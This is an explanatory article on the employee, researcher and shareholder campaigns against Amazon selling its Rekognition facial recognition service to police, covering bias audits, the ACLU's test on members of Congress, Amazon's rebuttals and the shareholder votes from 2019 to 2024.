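# The campaigns by employees, researchers and shareholders against Amazon Rekognition and police facial recognition

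## What did Amazon sell to the police, and what did its employees object to?

Amazon Rekognition is a cloud service that analyses images and video to find objects, text or faces. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing arm, has sold it since 2016, and its customers have included police forces. From 2018, civil liberties groups, AI researchers, shareholders and some of Amazon's own employees pressed the company to stop selling Rekognition to police and immigration authorities. In June 2020, Amazon paused police use of it.

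Rekognition offers both facial analysis and face matching. Facial analysis guesses attributes of a face, such as gender, age or mood, without identifying the person. Face matching compares a face with one or more stored faces to find the same person. Police bought Rekognition for face matching. People often call both functions "facial recognition", which later confused the argument over how accurate the product was.

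### How a police search works

A search needs a gallery of known faces, which AWS does not supply, so the customer uploads its own photographs. AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* describes the next steps. The software locates the face in each photograph, crops and straightens it, and converts it into a "face vector", a mathematical representation of the face. An officer then uploads a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera. The software converts that face into a vector too and compares it with those in the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score between 0 and 100, and the software removes faces that score below a threshold chosen by the customer. The remaining faces form a list of candidates, and a human has to decide whether any of them is the person in the picture.

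The customer sets the threshold. Lowering it puts more innocent people on the list, while raising it may leave out the right person. Rekognition's default was 80%. After the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported false matches for 28 members of Congress, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at AWS, wrote in July 2018 that 80% was the wrong setting for public safety and recommended 99%. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted his post.

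The risk of a false match grows with the number of photographs searched, so even a score of 99 does not mean a 99% chance of having found the right person. In a 2024 guide to the service, AWS published results from a laboratory called iBeta, which tested Rekognition on six demographic groups at a threshold of 95. In the group with the worst result, the software correctly rejected 99.99988% of pairs of different people, which leaves about 1.2 false matches per million comparisons. A search through 300,000 mugshots makes 300,000 comparisons, so at that rate it would produce an average of 0.36 false matches, or roughly one for every three searches. iBeta used sharp, well-lit, unobstructed photographs, which shop cameras rarely produce.

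The sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, was the first American law enforcement agency known to use Rekognition, and it did not run its searches the way AWS recommends. Washington Post journalists spent two days there in March 2019 for a report that the Daily Herald reprinted as *How Amazon's facial-recognition technology is supercharging local police*. In one case they reported, a woman left a hardware store without paying for an $11.99 tank of welding gas. A detective compared the store's footage with more than 300,000 mugshots taken at the county jail since 2001 and got a possible match. The police flagged the woman's license plate. Three months later an officer spotted the car, and a deputy handcuffed her.

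The county's system, built by the analyst Chris Adzima, at first returned up to five candidates, each with a similarity above 50% (GCN, 2017). By 2019 deputies got five candidates every time, however poor the match, and did not see the scores. Adzima told the Post that when a search returned no candidates, deputies wondered whether they had done something wrong. The change left only human judgment to keep a bad match from becoming a suspect. For training, deputies received an emailed copy of the office's policy and a short slide presentation. One slide showed a search on a mugshot of O.J. Simpson that had returned a white man with a beard. Deputies still needed other evidence before they could charge anyone.

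### What the ACLU disclosed in May 2018

Washington County and the city of Orlando, Florida, both became Rekognition customers in 2017. The trade press wrote admiringly about Washington County that year, but the wider public heard of it on 22 May 2018, when the ACLU released emails between Amazon staff and local officials. The ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement* summarises the six-month investigation that produced them. Agencies in California and Arizona had asked the county about the product, as had several "fusion centers", which pool information about people for local and federal agencies.

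Besides selling Rekognition to Washington County, Amazon offered the help of its product team and asked what features governments would like, according to the ACLU's *Amazon Teams Up With Government to Deploy Dangerous New Facial Recognition Technology*. It also offered to introduce the county to other government customers and to a maker of police body cameras. The county signed a non-disclosure agreement to learn about Amazon's plans, and later cited that agreement when it withheld documents from the ACLU. Neither Washington County nor Orlando could produce records showing that residents had had a chance to discuss the purchase. The county sheriff's office adopted a policy on using Rekognition only in April 2018, according to WHYY's *ACLU: Amazon shouldn't sell face-recognition tech to police*.

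The sheriff's office paid between $6 and $12 a month for Rekognition, a deputy told Bloomberg for *Amazon's AI Facial Recognition for Police Draws Ire of ACLU*. The Post later reported that the first upload of photographs cost roughly another $700. At that price, a police force hardly needs a budget decision to start. The county's chief public defender worried that such a cheap, easy tool would tempt agencies to experiment with something they did not fully understand.

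Orlando's project was more ambitious because it applied face matching to live video, but it was much smaller than the ACLU first reported. In May 2018 Ranju Das, who directed software development for Rekognition, told a conference in Seoul that Orlando had cameras all over the city and that Amazon searched their video in real time. The ACLU repeated this. A week later Das emailed the Orlando police to apologise for misspeaking. BuzzFeed News obtained the email for its article *With No Laws To Guide It*. The pilot used eight cameras, three of them on downtown streets, and its only "persons of interest" were seven police officers who had volunteered. Amazon absorbed the $39,000 cost.

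The ACLU was right about the kind of system, although by Amazon's account it was wrong about the scale. To pick out seven officers in a street, the software has to analyse the face of everybody who walks past, and the city had no written rules on whose photograph the police could add to the list. Orlando's police chief first told the public that the project was all internal, then acknowledged the three street cameras a day later.

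### The pitch to ICE

In the same weeks, Amazon was talking to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. The talks became public in October 2018 through The Daily Beast's *Amazon Pushes ICE to Buy Its Face Recognition Surveillance Tech*, in which the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published emails it had obtained under freedom of information law. ICE officials had met AWS staff in June at a California office of the consultancy McKinsey. On 15 June an Amazon salesperson followed up with Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), ICE's investigative branch, proposing a workshop on an unspecified "big HSI problem" and listing Rekognition's video analysis among the subjects for a technical briefing. On 31 July an Amazon representative sent ICE the company's rebuttal of the ACLU's test on members of Congress.

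Amazon confirmed that it had discussed Rekognition with ICE. It said the meeting was one of several McKinsey-sponsored technology "boot camps", and that it then followed up as it usually does with interested customers. ICE said it had no contract for Rekognition. The emails therefore show only a sales effort. They are also incomplete, because ICE released no messages from its own staff and declined to search the office that carries out deportations.

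### The letter of 21 June 2018

Six days after the sales email, a group of Amazon employees sent a letter to Jeff Bezos, then the company's chief executive. They signed it "Amazonians", and Gizmodo printed the full text.

The Amazon employees wrote when they did largely because the Trump administration, under its "zero tolerance" policy, was separating children from parents who had crossed from Mexico. The employees put the number at nearly 2,000 since 19 April. Protest had also just succeeded at Google, which told its staff earlier in June that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after employees objected. In the same week as the Amazon letter, Microsoft employees called on their company to cancel a cloud contract with ICE. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that Microsoft only supplied ICE with things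 like email, calendars and messaging.

The employees asked Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement and to stop providing infrastructure to Palantir and any other partner that enabled ICE. They also asked it to adopt transparency measures, including an account of which law enforcement agencies used Amazon's services and how.

The employees objected to the people who would be using the software: increasingly militarised police, authorities that targeted Black activists, and a deportation force that they accused of human rights abuses. "We don't have to wait to find out how these technologies will be used," they wrote. They did not mention error rates or racial bias in the software, and better accuracy would not have met their objection, because it would make the software more useful to a deportation agency. They also argued that people who build a technology share responsibility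 for its uses and should have "a choice in what we build". They cited IBM, whose machines had helped the Nazi government in the 1940s and which, they said, took no responsibility until it was too late.

The demand about Palantir went further than the one about Rekognition. Palantir is a data-analysis company whose software ICE used for detention and deportation, and it ran that software on AWS. Its 2014 contract with ICE was worth $41 million, according to a news report that the Social Science Research Council excerpted. Gizmodo's reporter thought Amazon's employees were the first to ask a company to remove a customer from a cloud platform, since earlier protests had targeted particular contracts. Nadella defended Microsoft by distinguishing general-purpose computing from tools made for a harmful purpose. The Amazon employees rejected that distinction but gave no test for which companies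 Amazon should drop, and "enable ICE" could cover a great many companies that rent servers.

This was also the employees' only concrete link between Amazon and ICE, because they did not mention the Rekognition pitch. The October emails later strengthened their case.

The call for transparency was the mildest of their requests, and Amazon could have met it without losing any customers. Congressmen Ellison and Cleaver also asked Bezos how many and which law enforcement agencies were using Rekognition.

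Business Insider reported that more than 100 people, including some senior engineers, had signed at first. By mid-October the number had passed 450, according to a GeekWire report carried by KTVB, an Idaho television station. These may have been two different letters, because an employee spoke in October of a letter sent only a few weeks before. The signatories were a small minority, less than a tenth of one per cent of Amazon's more than 500,000 employees, though a great many of those employees worked in warehouses and had nothing to do with AWS.

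The October figure came from an anonymous employee whose identity had been verified by editors at the publishing site Medium. In an article there, the employee repeated the demands and added an argument missing from the June letter, calling Rekognition "a flawed technology that reinforces existing bias", as quoted in Police Magazine's *Anonymous Amazon Employee Publishes Op-Ed Opposing Sale of Facial Recognition Tech* (2018). Between the letter and the article, the ACLU had run its test on members of Congress. The new argument was easier to support with numbers, but Amazon could answer it by fixing the product and continuing to sell it. Business Insider reported that the employee told a Medium columnist that management had responded to the letter with "radio silence".

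### Amazon's answer

Wood had already defended Amazon on 1 June in AWS's *Some quick thoughts on the public discussion regarding facial recognition*, a reply to the ACLU. When reporters asked about the employees, the company referred them to that reply (Gray, 2018, *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*).

Wood began with the benefits, saying that customers were using Rekognition to prevent human trafficking and to reunite missing children with their families. The trafficking claim had a factual basis, since Marinus Analytics supplies agencies with a tool built on Rekognition that searches millions of records for trafficking victims. The employees had asked Amazon to end all sales to law enforcement. That request, read literally, would have cut off investigators doing this work, and the employees did not address this problem.

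On misuse, Wood pointed to the acceptable-use policy, which allowed AWS to cut off any customer that broke the law or violated people's rights, including constitutional rights. He wrote that no one had reported any abuse by law enforcement. He also thought it wrong to ban a promising technology because someone might misuse it, and said the world would be very different if the same reasoning had kept people from buying computers.

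The employees wanted Amazon to refuse one class of customer, not to ban face matching, so the comparison with computers does not answer their objection. The absence of reported abuse is also weak evidence, because defendants cannot complain about searches they don't know about. Deputies in Washington County did not have to mention face searches in their arrest reports. They logged more than 1,000 searches in 2018, but a records request turned up only nine case reports that mentioned one. Kade Crockford of the ACLU made a similar point to Gizmodo, saying that if Amazon does not know how its customers use the technology, it cannot know whether they are breaking its terms.

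In July 2018 Teresa Carlson, who ran AWS's public-sector business, acknowledged that "Employees need a voice" (The Intercept, 2018), but she also said that Amazon "unwaveringly" supported law enforcement, defence and intelligence agencies (Fox News, *ACLU calls out Amazon's facial recognition tool*). On 15 October, the day before the anonymous article, Bezos told a conference in San Francisco that Amazon would keep supporting the Defense Department and that a leader has to make the right decision even when it is unpopular (Vanian, 2018, *Amazon's Jeff Bezos Talks Government Contracts and Blue Origin Rockets*). He was talking about Pentagon contracts, but the same attitude plainly extends to Rekognition.

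The employees got their first direct reply in November, nearly five months after the letter, at a company-wide meeting for which Amazon had screened the questions. One question was what the company was doing about the concerns over sales to police and ICE. According to the transcript in BuzzFeed News' *Amazon Execs Addressed Concerns About Amazon Rekognition And ICE*, Bezos passed it to Andy Jassy, the head of AWS. Jassy said that a company that large would have a wide range of opinions and that he felt "really strongly" about the product's value to customers, in law enforcement and elsewhere. He repeated Wood's examples, the terms of service and the comparison with computers. He added that in a democracy the government often has the job of setting the rules for a technology, and that Amazon would follow such rules "if and when that happens".

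The strongest part of Amazon's defence is that legislators should set the limits. Voters can remove legislators but did not elect Amazon's managers or engineers, and a rule made by one seller does not bind its competitors. But no federal law governed facial recognition in 2018, so leaving the limits to Congress meant selling without any in the meantime. Later that month Jassy told reporters that people could do harm with such services and that Amazon was advising officials on how to regulate them, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon executive defends facial recognition and says company advising government on regulations*.

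After the meeting, one employee told BuzzFeed News that it was hard to trust a safeguard that worked only "post-mortem". Another complained to Gizmodo that Jassy's test amounted to checking whether a use was blatantly illegal, which was "the lowest possible standard" for a company that tells its staff to insist on the highest standards.

By the end of 2018 Amazon had met none of the three demands. It was still selling Rekognition to police, Palantir still ran on AWS, and the company had published no list of agencies. In a letter to Amazon in January 2019, released by Human Rights Watch (2019), campaigners complained that it had refused to give Congress even basic information about its government customers, and that the FBI was now trying out Rekognition as well. Orlando had let its pilot lapse in the week after the employees wrote, following a month of public criticism, but started a second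 one in October. *Orlando Police Department Ends Facial Recognition Pilot Program With Amazon* (Samsel, 2019) reported that the city gave up for good in July 2019, after 15 months in which it never got the software to work consistently with its cameras. Google had answered its employees' protest by letting one contract run out and publishing principles for its work on AI. Amazon's employees were asking their company to give up a whole market that it was still trying to build, and a few hundred signatures were not enough to force it to.

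## Was the audit of Rekognition sound?

In January 2019, three months after an anonymous Amazon employee called Rekognition biased, Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto and Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab published an audit of it. In such an audit, outsiders test a commercial system and compare its error rates across groups of people. Rekognition got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31% of the time and made no such errors with lighter-skinned men. The audit was a sound test of how well Rekognition guessed gender, but it did not test how well the product matched faces, which is what police bought it to do.

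### How the audit worked

The audit's method came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which had found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard set of test photographs and 86.2% of another. A system could score well on such sets while failing on dark faces. Buolamwini and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru therefore assembled their own set of photographs, showing 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types, and grouped the types into "lighter" and "darker". Darker-skinned people made up 46.4% of the set, and women 44.6%.

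In May 2017 they ran the photographs through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. The programs got the gender wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same photographs. They added Kairos, a small face recognition company that had responded publicly to the first study, and Amazon, because its sales to police had come to light. They used each service as an ordinary software developer would, sending in the photographs and recording whether it classified each face as male or female. The table gives errors as percentages of the faces detected, so it excludes photographs in which the software found no face.

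| Company | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Darker-skinned women in May 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.48 | 1.52 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 20.8 |
| Megvii | 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 34.5 |
| IBM | 4.41 | 16.97 | 0.63 | 2.37 | 0.26 | 34.7 |
| Kairos | 6.60 | 22.50 | 1.30 | 6.40 | 0.00 | not tested |
| Amazon | 8.66 | 31.37 | 1.26 | 7.12 | 0.00 | not tested |

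Amazon's 31% error rate for darker-skinned women amounts to about 85 of some 270 women. With a sample that size, chance could move the figure by five or six points either way, far too little to explain the gap. Poor lighting in the photographs of darker-skinned people is also an unlikely explanation, because Microsoft's software misread only 1.5% of the same women.

The three companies in the first study had all improved, Microsoft and Megvii dramatically and IBM by about half. Buolamwini and Gebru had warned them by sending them the paper in December 2017, two months before the press named them, and each company released a new version within about six months of publication. An IBM researcher told MIT News that the company's new model used half a million images with balanced types. He said the model was not specifically a response to the paper, though IBM had taken up the questions Buolamwini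 raised.

The first audit had not named Amazon, whose result was now close to those of IBM and Megvii in 2017. Raji and Buolamwini wanted to know whether naming a company makes it fix its product, and their results suggest that it does. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence of bias, because they could compare the named companies with only two others and had no earlier measurements of those two.

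### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood replied for AWS a day after the results appeared, in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Michael Punke, AWS's head of public policy, followed with *Some Thoughts on Facial Recognition Legislation*. Buolamwini answered Wood in a long post, which Biometric Update summarised in *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. On 3 April 2019 a group of AI researchers answered both men in an open letter.

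Wood's main objection was that the audit had tested the wrong function. Gender classification is part of facial analysis, which customers mostly use to search photo catalogues. Police use face matching, and Wood wrote that the two are "completely different" in their technology and training data. *Note to Press* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accused the press of conflating them. The accusation had some merit. An Insurance Journal article, *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019), described Amazon as "badly misidentifying darker-hued women", although the audit had tested gender classification, not identification.

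Buolamwini replied that every system that analyses faces needs testing for bias, and that police can use a guess at gender to narrow a search. The second point would apply only to a force that filtered its searches by gender. The letter's signatories disputed Wood's technical claim. They wrote that many researchers regard recognition as one form of facial analysis, and that developers can train analysis software on data collected for recognition. They concluded that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other".

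Wood was right that 31% is not a rate of false matches, and it cannot be converted into one. A gender classifier sorts faces into two categories. It can misclassify a woman even if the matching software distinguishes her from every other woman in the gallery, and a system that never misclassified gender could still confuse two sisters. The signatories were right that the result was a good reason to test matching on darker-skinned women, but it could not be used to predict what such a test would find.

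Wood also complained that the researchers had used an outdated version, saying Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018. But the audit took place in August, so it tested the version Amazon was selling then, more than a year after Washington County became a customer. Buolamwini added that some customers stay on old versions, and asked how many had moved to the new one. Wood's objection limits the finding to the August version but does not refute it. It also weakens his complaint that AWS could not reproduce the results, since a test of the November software cannot show whether the August software made those mistakes.

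Amazon did improve at gender classification, the task the audit had tested. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) found that Amazon had updated its system after the audit and that its gaps between groups were now smallest on that task. Companies evidently fix what auditors measure, so progress on gender classification may not mean progress on other tasks.

The third dispute was over the confidence scores that Rekognition attaches to its guesses. Wood wrote that the researchers had not disclosed their confidence threshold. They had used none, and took whichever gender scored higher. When IBM ran its own replica of the audit, it reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, against Raji and Buolamwini's 16.97%, because it counted only guesses made with more than 99% confidence. Discarding doubtful guesses leaves some people unclassified, so a company that does it should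 also report how many. Buolamwini pointed out that software can be confident and wrong, and that users often keep the default settings. Wood did recommend a 99% threshold, but for police face matching, which he had said was completely different from the function the audit tested.

Finally, Wood cited Amazon's own tests. AWS ran the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnicities, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Buolamwini replied that Amazon had given too little information about the images for anyone to assess the result. The letter's signatories objected that ethnicity is a poor substitute for skin type, because people of the same ethnicity can have very different skin types. Both objections are valid. The test may well have been accurate, but Amazon published neither the images nor the error rates.

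AWS also searched for photographs from parliamentary websites among a million other faces, and reported no false matches at a threshold of 99%. This was Amazon's most relevant evidence because it tested matching. Even a thousand such searches would involve a billion comparisons. But Wood did not say how many searches AWS ran, how often the software missed the right person, or how many of the million faces belonged to darker-skinned women.

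Punke accused the outside testers of refusing to share their data. According to the letter, as reported in Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, he was wrong about *Gender Shades*. The photographs were available under licence, and IBM and Microsoft, which could not license them, had got comparable results by following the paper's instructions.

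### The researchers' letter

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both then at Google, wrote the first draft. Bloomberg's *Amazon Schooled on AI Facial Technology By Turing Award Winner* counted 26 signatories on the day of publication, while the ACLU counted 25. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Anima Anandkumar, a former principal scientist at AWS. Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* later put the number at around 45, and Gebru's *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) put it at 78.

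The signatories called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to law enforcement because the laws and safeguards to prevent misuse did not exist. The Amazon employees' demand in June 2018 had not depended on whether such protections existed. Bengio told Bloomberg he hoped for regulation so that companies that behave well would not lose out to those that don't. Amazon also wanted legislators to set the limits, but the signatories wanted sales to stop until legislators had done so.

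The letter contained no new measurements, and Gebru was defending a method she had helped to invent. It was valuable for its technical rebuttal and for who was willing to sign it, including staff of Google, Microsoft and Facebook. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reports that the signatories also warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than it deserves.

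In May 2019, Buolamwini also told a House committee that face-based tools are open to abuse however accurate they are, and asked Congress for a moratorium on police adoption (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019).

### The ACLU's test on Congress

The ACLU had tested face matching in July 2018. It built a gallery of 25,000 arrest photographs, as AWS noted, and searched it for all 535 members of Congress at Rekognition's default threshold of 80%. The software falsely matched 28 of them with people who had been arrested.

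The test compared each of 535 members with 25,000 photographs, for a total of 13,375,000 comparisons. The false match rate was about 2.1 per million comparisons (slightly higher if any member matched several photographs), but each member had 25,000 chances of a false match, so 28 of the 535, or 5.2%, were falsely matched. At the same rate per comparison, a search of Washington County's gallery of 300,000 mugshots would produce an average of 0.6 false matches.

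Similar arithmetic applies when police scan crowds. When hardly anyone in a crowd is on the watchlist, even a low error rate can make most alerts false. In her testimony, Buolamwini cited a false-positive rate of 91% reported by South Wales Police in Britain, which was the share of the system's alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by it misidentified.

The ACLU's evidence of racial bias was weaker than its evidence of false matches. People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 11 of the 28 false matches (39%). About 10% of non-white members were falsely matched, against 4% of white members; Gizmodo mistakenly reported the 39% as the error rate for non-white members. A gap that size is unlikely to be chance, though it rests on eleven people. It also depends on the mix of people in the arrest photographs, which the ACLU did not publish. If Black people were overrepresented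 in them, Black members of Congress had more lookalikes to match.

Wood recommended a 99% threshold and said that AWS had repeated the search at that setting against more than 850,000 faces and found no false matches. This is a good answer about what Rekognition can do, but it leaves open how police would use it, because 80% was Amazon's own default and nothing in the software made them change it.

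Washington County's sheriff's office, which Amazon often presented as a model customer, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later added that it used the results only as leads and that officers made the decisions. By then its system returned five candidates for every search, so at least four had to be wrong unless the gallery held several photographs of the same person. An analyst in neighbouring Clackamas County had complained in an email that Rekognition's documentation was "very lacking or wrong". The ACLU's test was therefore closer to police practice on the threshold than Amazon's was. It also made matching easier for Rekognition, because it used official portraits, which are much easier to match than footage from a shop's camera.

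### Later tests and wrongful arrests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a far larger test of matching in December 2019, covering 189 algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. In searches of a gallery, African American women often had the highest false match rates. The researchers' suspicion that bias extended to matching was therefore correct for much of the industry. But the gap varied widely between algorithms, and a few of the most accurate showed no detectable gap in gallery searches.

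NIST did not test Rekognition. Wood had explained in January that the service ran only on Amazon's servers and could not be downloaded for testing. The later iBeta results suggest that false matches had become rare in every group tested, at least with good photographs.

The best-known wrongful arrests involved vendors other than Amazon. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after a search using DataWorks Plus software, which ran algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. In 2022 police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid, who is also Black, for six days over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after a Louisiana sheriff's office used Clearview AI. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of carjacking.

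Human review, the safeguard Punke recommended, did not protect Williams. A security contractor who had seen only the shop's video picked him out of a set of photos, and the police treated this as confirmation. A 2024 settlement with Williams, which the ACLU helped to negotiate, bars Detroit police from arresting anyone based on a face match alone or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

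## What did Amazon's shareholders ask for, and how did they vote?

Some Amazon shareholders complained to Bezos about Rekognition before Amazon's employees did. On 15 June 2018, 19 investors signed a letter to him, which the ACLU published as *Fiduciary Oversight* (2018). The signatories included asset managers such as Harrington Investments and Arjuna Capital, and Catholic religious orders such as the Maryknoll Sisters. The ACLU delivered the letter to Amazon's headquarters three days later with more than 150,000 petition signatures, according to its *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018).

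The investors raised civil rights concerns and warned that surveillance work could hurt Amazon's share price, giving Facebook's recent troubles as an example. They also feared sales to authoritarian governments, and wrote that apartheid South Africa would have welcomed such a tool for enforcing its pass system.

The investors' letter asked Amazon to halt the "expansion, further development, and marketing" of Rekognition to governments until the board had examined the risks and adopted safeguards. The ACLU presented it as a demand to stop providing the technology to governments, but the investors' terms would have let Amazon keep Washington County as a customer and resume sales once it had a policy. The employees, who wrote six days later, wanted Amazon to stop selling to police regardless of any policy the board adopted.

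In November 2018 a much larger group of 114 investors, with more than $2.6 trillion under management, wrote to Amazon about a range of issues. They complained that the company had "purposefully avoided constructive and substantive dialogue" and often left shareholders no option but to file formal proposals. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of religious and other investors, quotes the letter in *Shareholders to Present a Slate of Proposals at Amazon Annual Meeting* (2019).

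### How the proposals reached the ballot

A shareholder proposal is a request put to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a public company to include a qualifying proposal in the materials it sends shareholders before the meeting, unless one of the rule's exclusions applies. A company that wants to leave a proposal out must notify the SEC and the shareholder who filed it, and state its legal grounds, according to *Complaint Challenging Restrictions on Shareholder Proposal Rights* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

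For decades, SEC staff weighed both sides' arguments and, if they agreed with the company, promised not to recommend enforcement action against it. ICCR's *Statement on the SEC's Decision to Discontinue Responding to No-Action Requests* (2026) describes this process and notes that only a court could definitively decide whether an exclusion applied. The proposals are advisory, so a board may ignore even a majority vote.

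Investors filed two proposals on Rekognition in December 2018, both with the help of Open MIC, a group that organises shareholder campaigns. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order in New York, asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to governments unless an outside evaluation found that it did not contribute to "actual or potential violations" of civil and human rights, according to CNN's *Amazon wins facial-recognition vote, but concerns about the tech aren't going away*. Few products could pass that test, because an evaluator would have to rule out every potential violation.

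Harrington Investments asked only for an independent study of the threat to privacy and civil rights, the extent of sales to repressive governments, and the financial risk to Amazon. Harrington refiled the request in later years, and the version published by Open MIC (2020) allowed Amazon to keep the cost reasonable and leave out proprietary information.

Amazon asked the SEC's staff to let it omit both. Nelson (2019), in *Amazon must allow proposals on facial recognition technology and hate speech*, summarises its three arguments:

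- **Rekognition was too small to matter.** It was one of 165 AWS services and fell below the rule's threshold of 5% of assets, earnings and sales. The investors replied that distrust of Rekognition could spread to products such as Alexa.
- **The proposals concerned ordinary business.** Companies may exclude proposals about day-to-day management unless they raise a significant policy issue. Amazon said these dealt only with potential misuse by customers, which its terms already prohibited. The investors pointed out that an Amazon spokesperson had called for regulation.
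- **The study duplicated the ban.** The investors answered that the ban would stop sales, while the study would only disclose information.

The staff rejected all three arguments. Amazon appealed to the full commission and lost on 3 April 2019, according to Open MIC's *A Win for Shareholders in Effort to Halt Sales*. But the staff let Amazon omit two vaguer proposals that spring, one about its impact on communities and one about a board committee on "societal risk".

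Amazon's argument that Rekognition contributed very little to its finances also weakened its case for keeping police customers. If the argument was right, giving them up would have cost the company very little.

### How shareholders voted

Shareholders voted on the proposed ban and study on 22 May 2019. In 2020, investors asked for a report on potential misuse by customers instead of a ban. From 2021, they asked for a report on "customer due diligence", meaning the checks Amazon makes on who is buying its technology and what they will do with it. The due diligence request covered more than Rekognition. The Sisters of St. Joseph led it in 2022 and the American Baptist Home Mission Societies in 2024.

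| Year | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ban on government sales | 2.4% |
| 2019 | Study of Rekognition | 27.5% |
| 2020 | Study of Rekognition | 32.1% |
| 2020 | Report on customer misuse | 32.0% |
| 2021 | Study of Rekognition | 34.3% |
| 2021 | Report on customer due diligence | 35.3% |
| 2022 | Study of Rekognition | 40.7% |
| 2022 | Report on customer due diligence | 40.3% |
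| 2023 | Study of Rekognition | 37.5% |
| 2024 | Report on customer due diligence | 16.8% |

The 2019 figures come from Dastin (2019), *Amazon facial recognition ban won just 2% of shareholder vote*, and the 2020 figures from SOC Investment Group (2020). The 2021 percentages are calculated from vote counts in GeekWire. The 2022 results come from ICCR's *Shareholder Proposals Appearing on the 2022 Amazon Proxy Ballot* (2022). The last two rows come from a database kept by the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network, under *Rekognition* and *Report on Customer Due Diligence at AMAZON.COM, INC*. The 2019 percentages count abstentions as votes cast, but the 2020 and 2021 percentages do not, so the rise after 2019 was slightly smaller than it looks.

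The study received more than eleven times as many votes as the ban. Many investors evidently wanted to know more about the risks, but almost none supported the Sisters' terms for halting sales to governments. Shareholders therefore gave very little support to the main demand of both the employees and the AI researchers, that Amazon stop selling to police.

Bezos's stake lowered support for every proposal. He controlled 16% of the shares in 2019, and the board recommended voting against both proposals. Without his shares, support for the study was 37%, according to Open MIC's *In Strong Showing for First-of-its-Kind Shareholder Proposal*. Many other shareholders did not vote, so his 16% of the shares made up roughly a quarter of the votes, and the study would have needed about two-thirds of the remaining votes to win a majority. SOC Investment Group made a similar calculation for 2020 and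 put outside support at about 40% for both proposals. Most of the outside investors' votes were therefore also against the proposals.

### The board's case and the investors' reply

Amazon's board opposed the proposals every year. The company gave its reasons in *Invitation to Respond* (2023), a statement to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It said that in six years of offering Rekognition, AWS had "not received a single verified report" of the product being used in the harmful way the investors described. It also said that Credo AI, a responsible AI company, had evaluated Rekognition and found that it performed well across demographic groups, and that Amazon had paused police use of face matching in criminal investigations.

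Wood had made much the same point about the absence of reported abuse in 2018, and it was no stronger as evidence now. The word "verified" weakens it further, because Amazon did not explain who would verify a report or how. The Credo AI evaluation is better evidence, but it addressed only bias. Harrington had also asked about sales to repressive governments and the risk to Amazon's finances, which a test of accuracy cannot measure.

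In the same statement, Amazon cited an outside audit of Ring, its doorbell-camera business, as proof of its good conduct. The Policing Project at New York University carried out the audit, and Ring made more than a hundred changes during it. The audit also shows that Amazon could open a surveillance product to outside scrutiny and benefit from it, which is close to what Harrington wanted for Rekognition.

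Amazon announced a pause on police use shortly after the May 2020 vote, but support for the study still rose in each of the next two years. PRI's *Rekognition* records that the asset manager EFG explained its 2022 vote by saying that Amazon had acknowledged the risks by pausing but had not made clear what it would do later, particularly if Congress passed no law. Another manager, Anima, gave almost the same explanation word for word in 2023, so both had probably taken it from a firm that advises investors on how to vote. A third manager, Candriam, called the pause a "de facto admission" that the technology could do serious harm.

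Harrington's 2023 text raised the narrower problem that the pause applied to police, and it was unclear whether other government agencies could still use the product. Harrington noted that 19 of 24 federal agencies surveyed in 2021 used facial recognition, though that figure covers all suppliers, not just Amazon. These objections were stronger than the claim that Rekognition threatened Amazon's finances, because Amazon could have answered them by publishing a few sentences about whom the pause covered and what would end it.

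### Why support fell

Support for the due diligence report fell from 40.3% in 2022 to 16.8% in 2024. Bezos's stake was shrinking, so his votes cannot explain the drop. By 2026 his stake was just over 9% (Grogan-Fenn, *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*, 2026).

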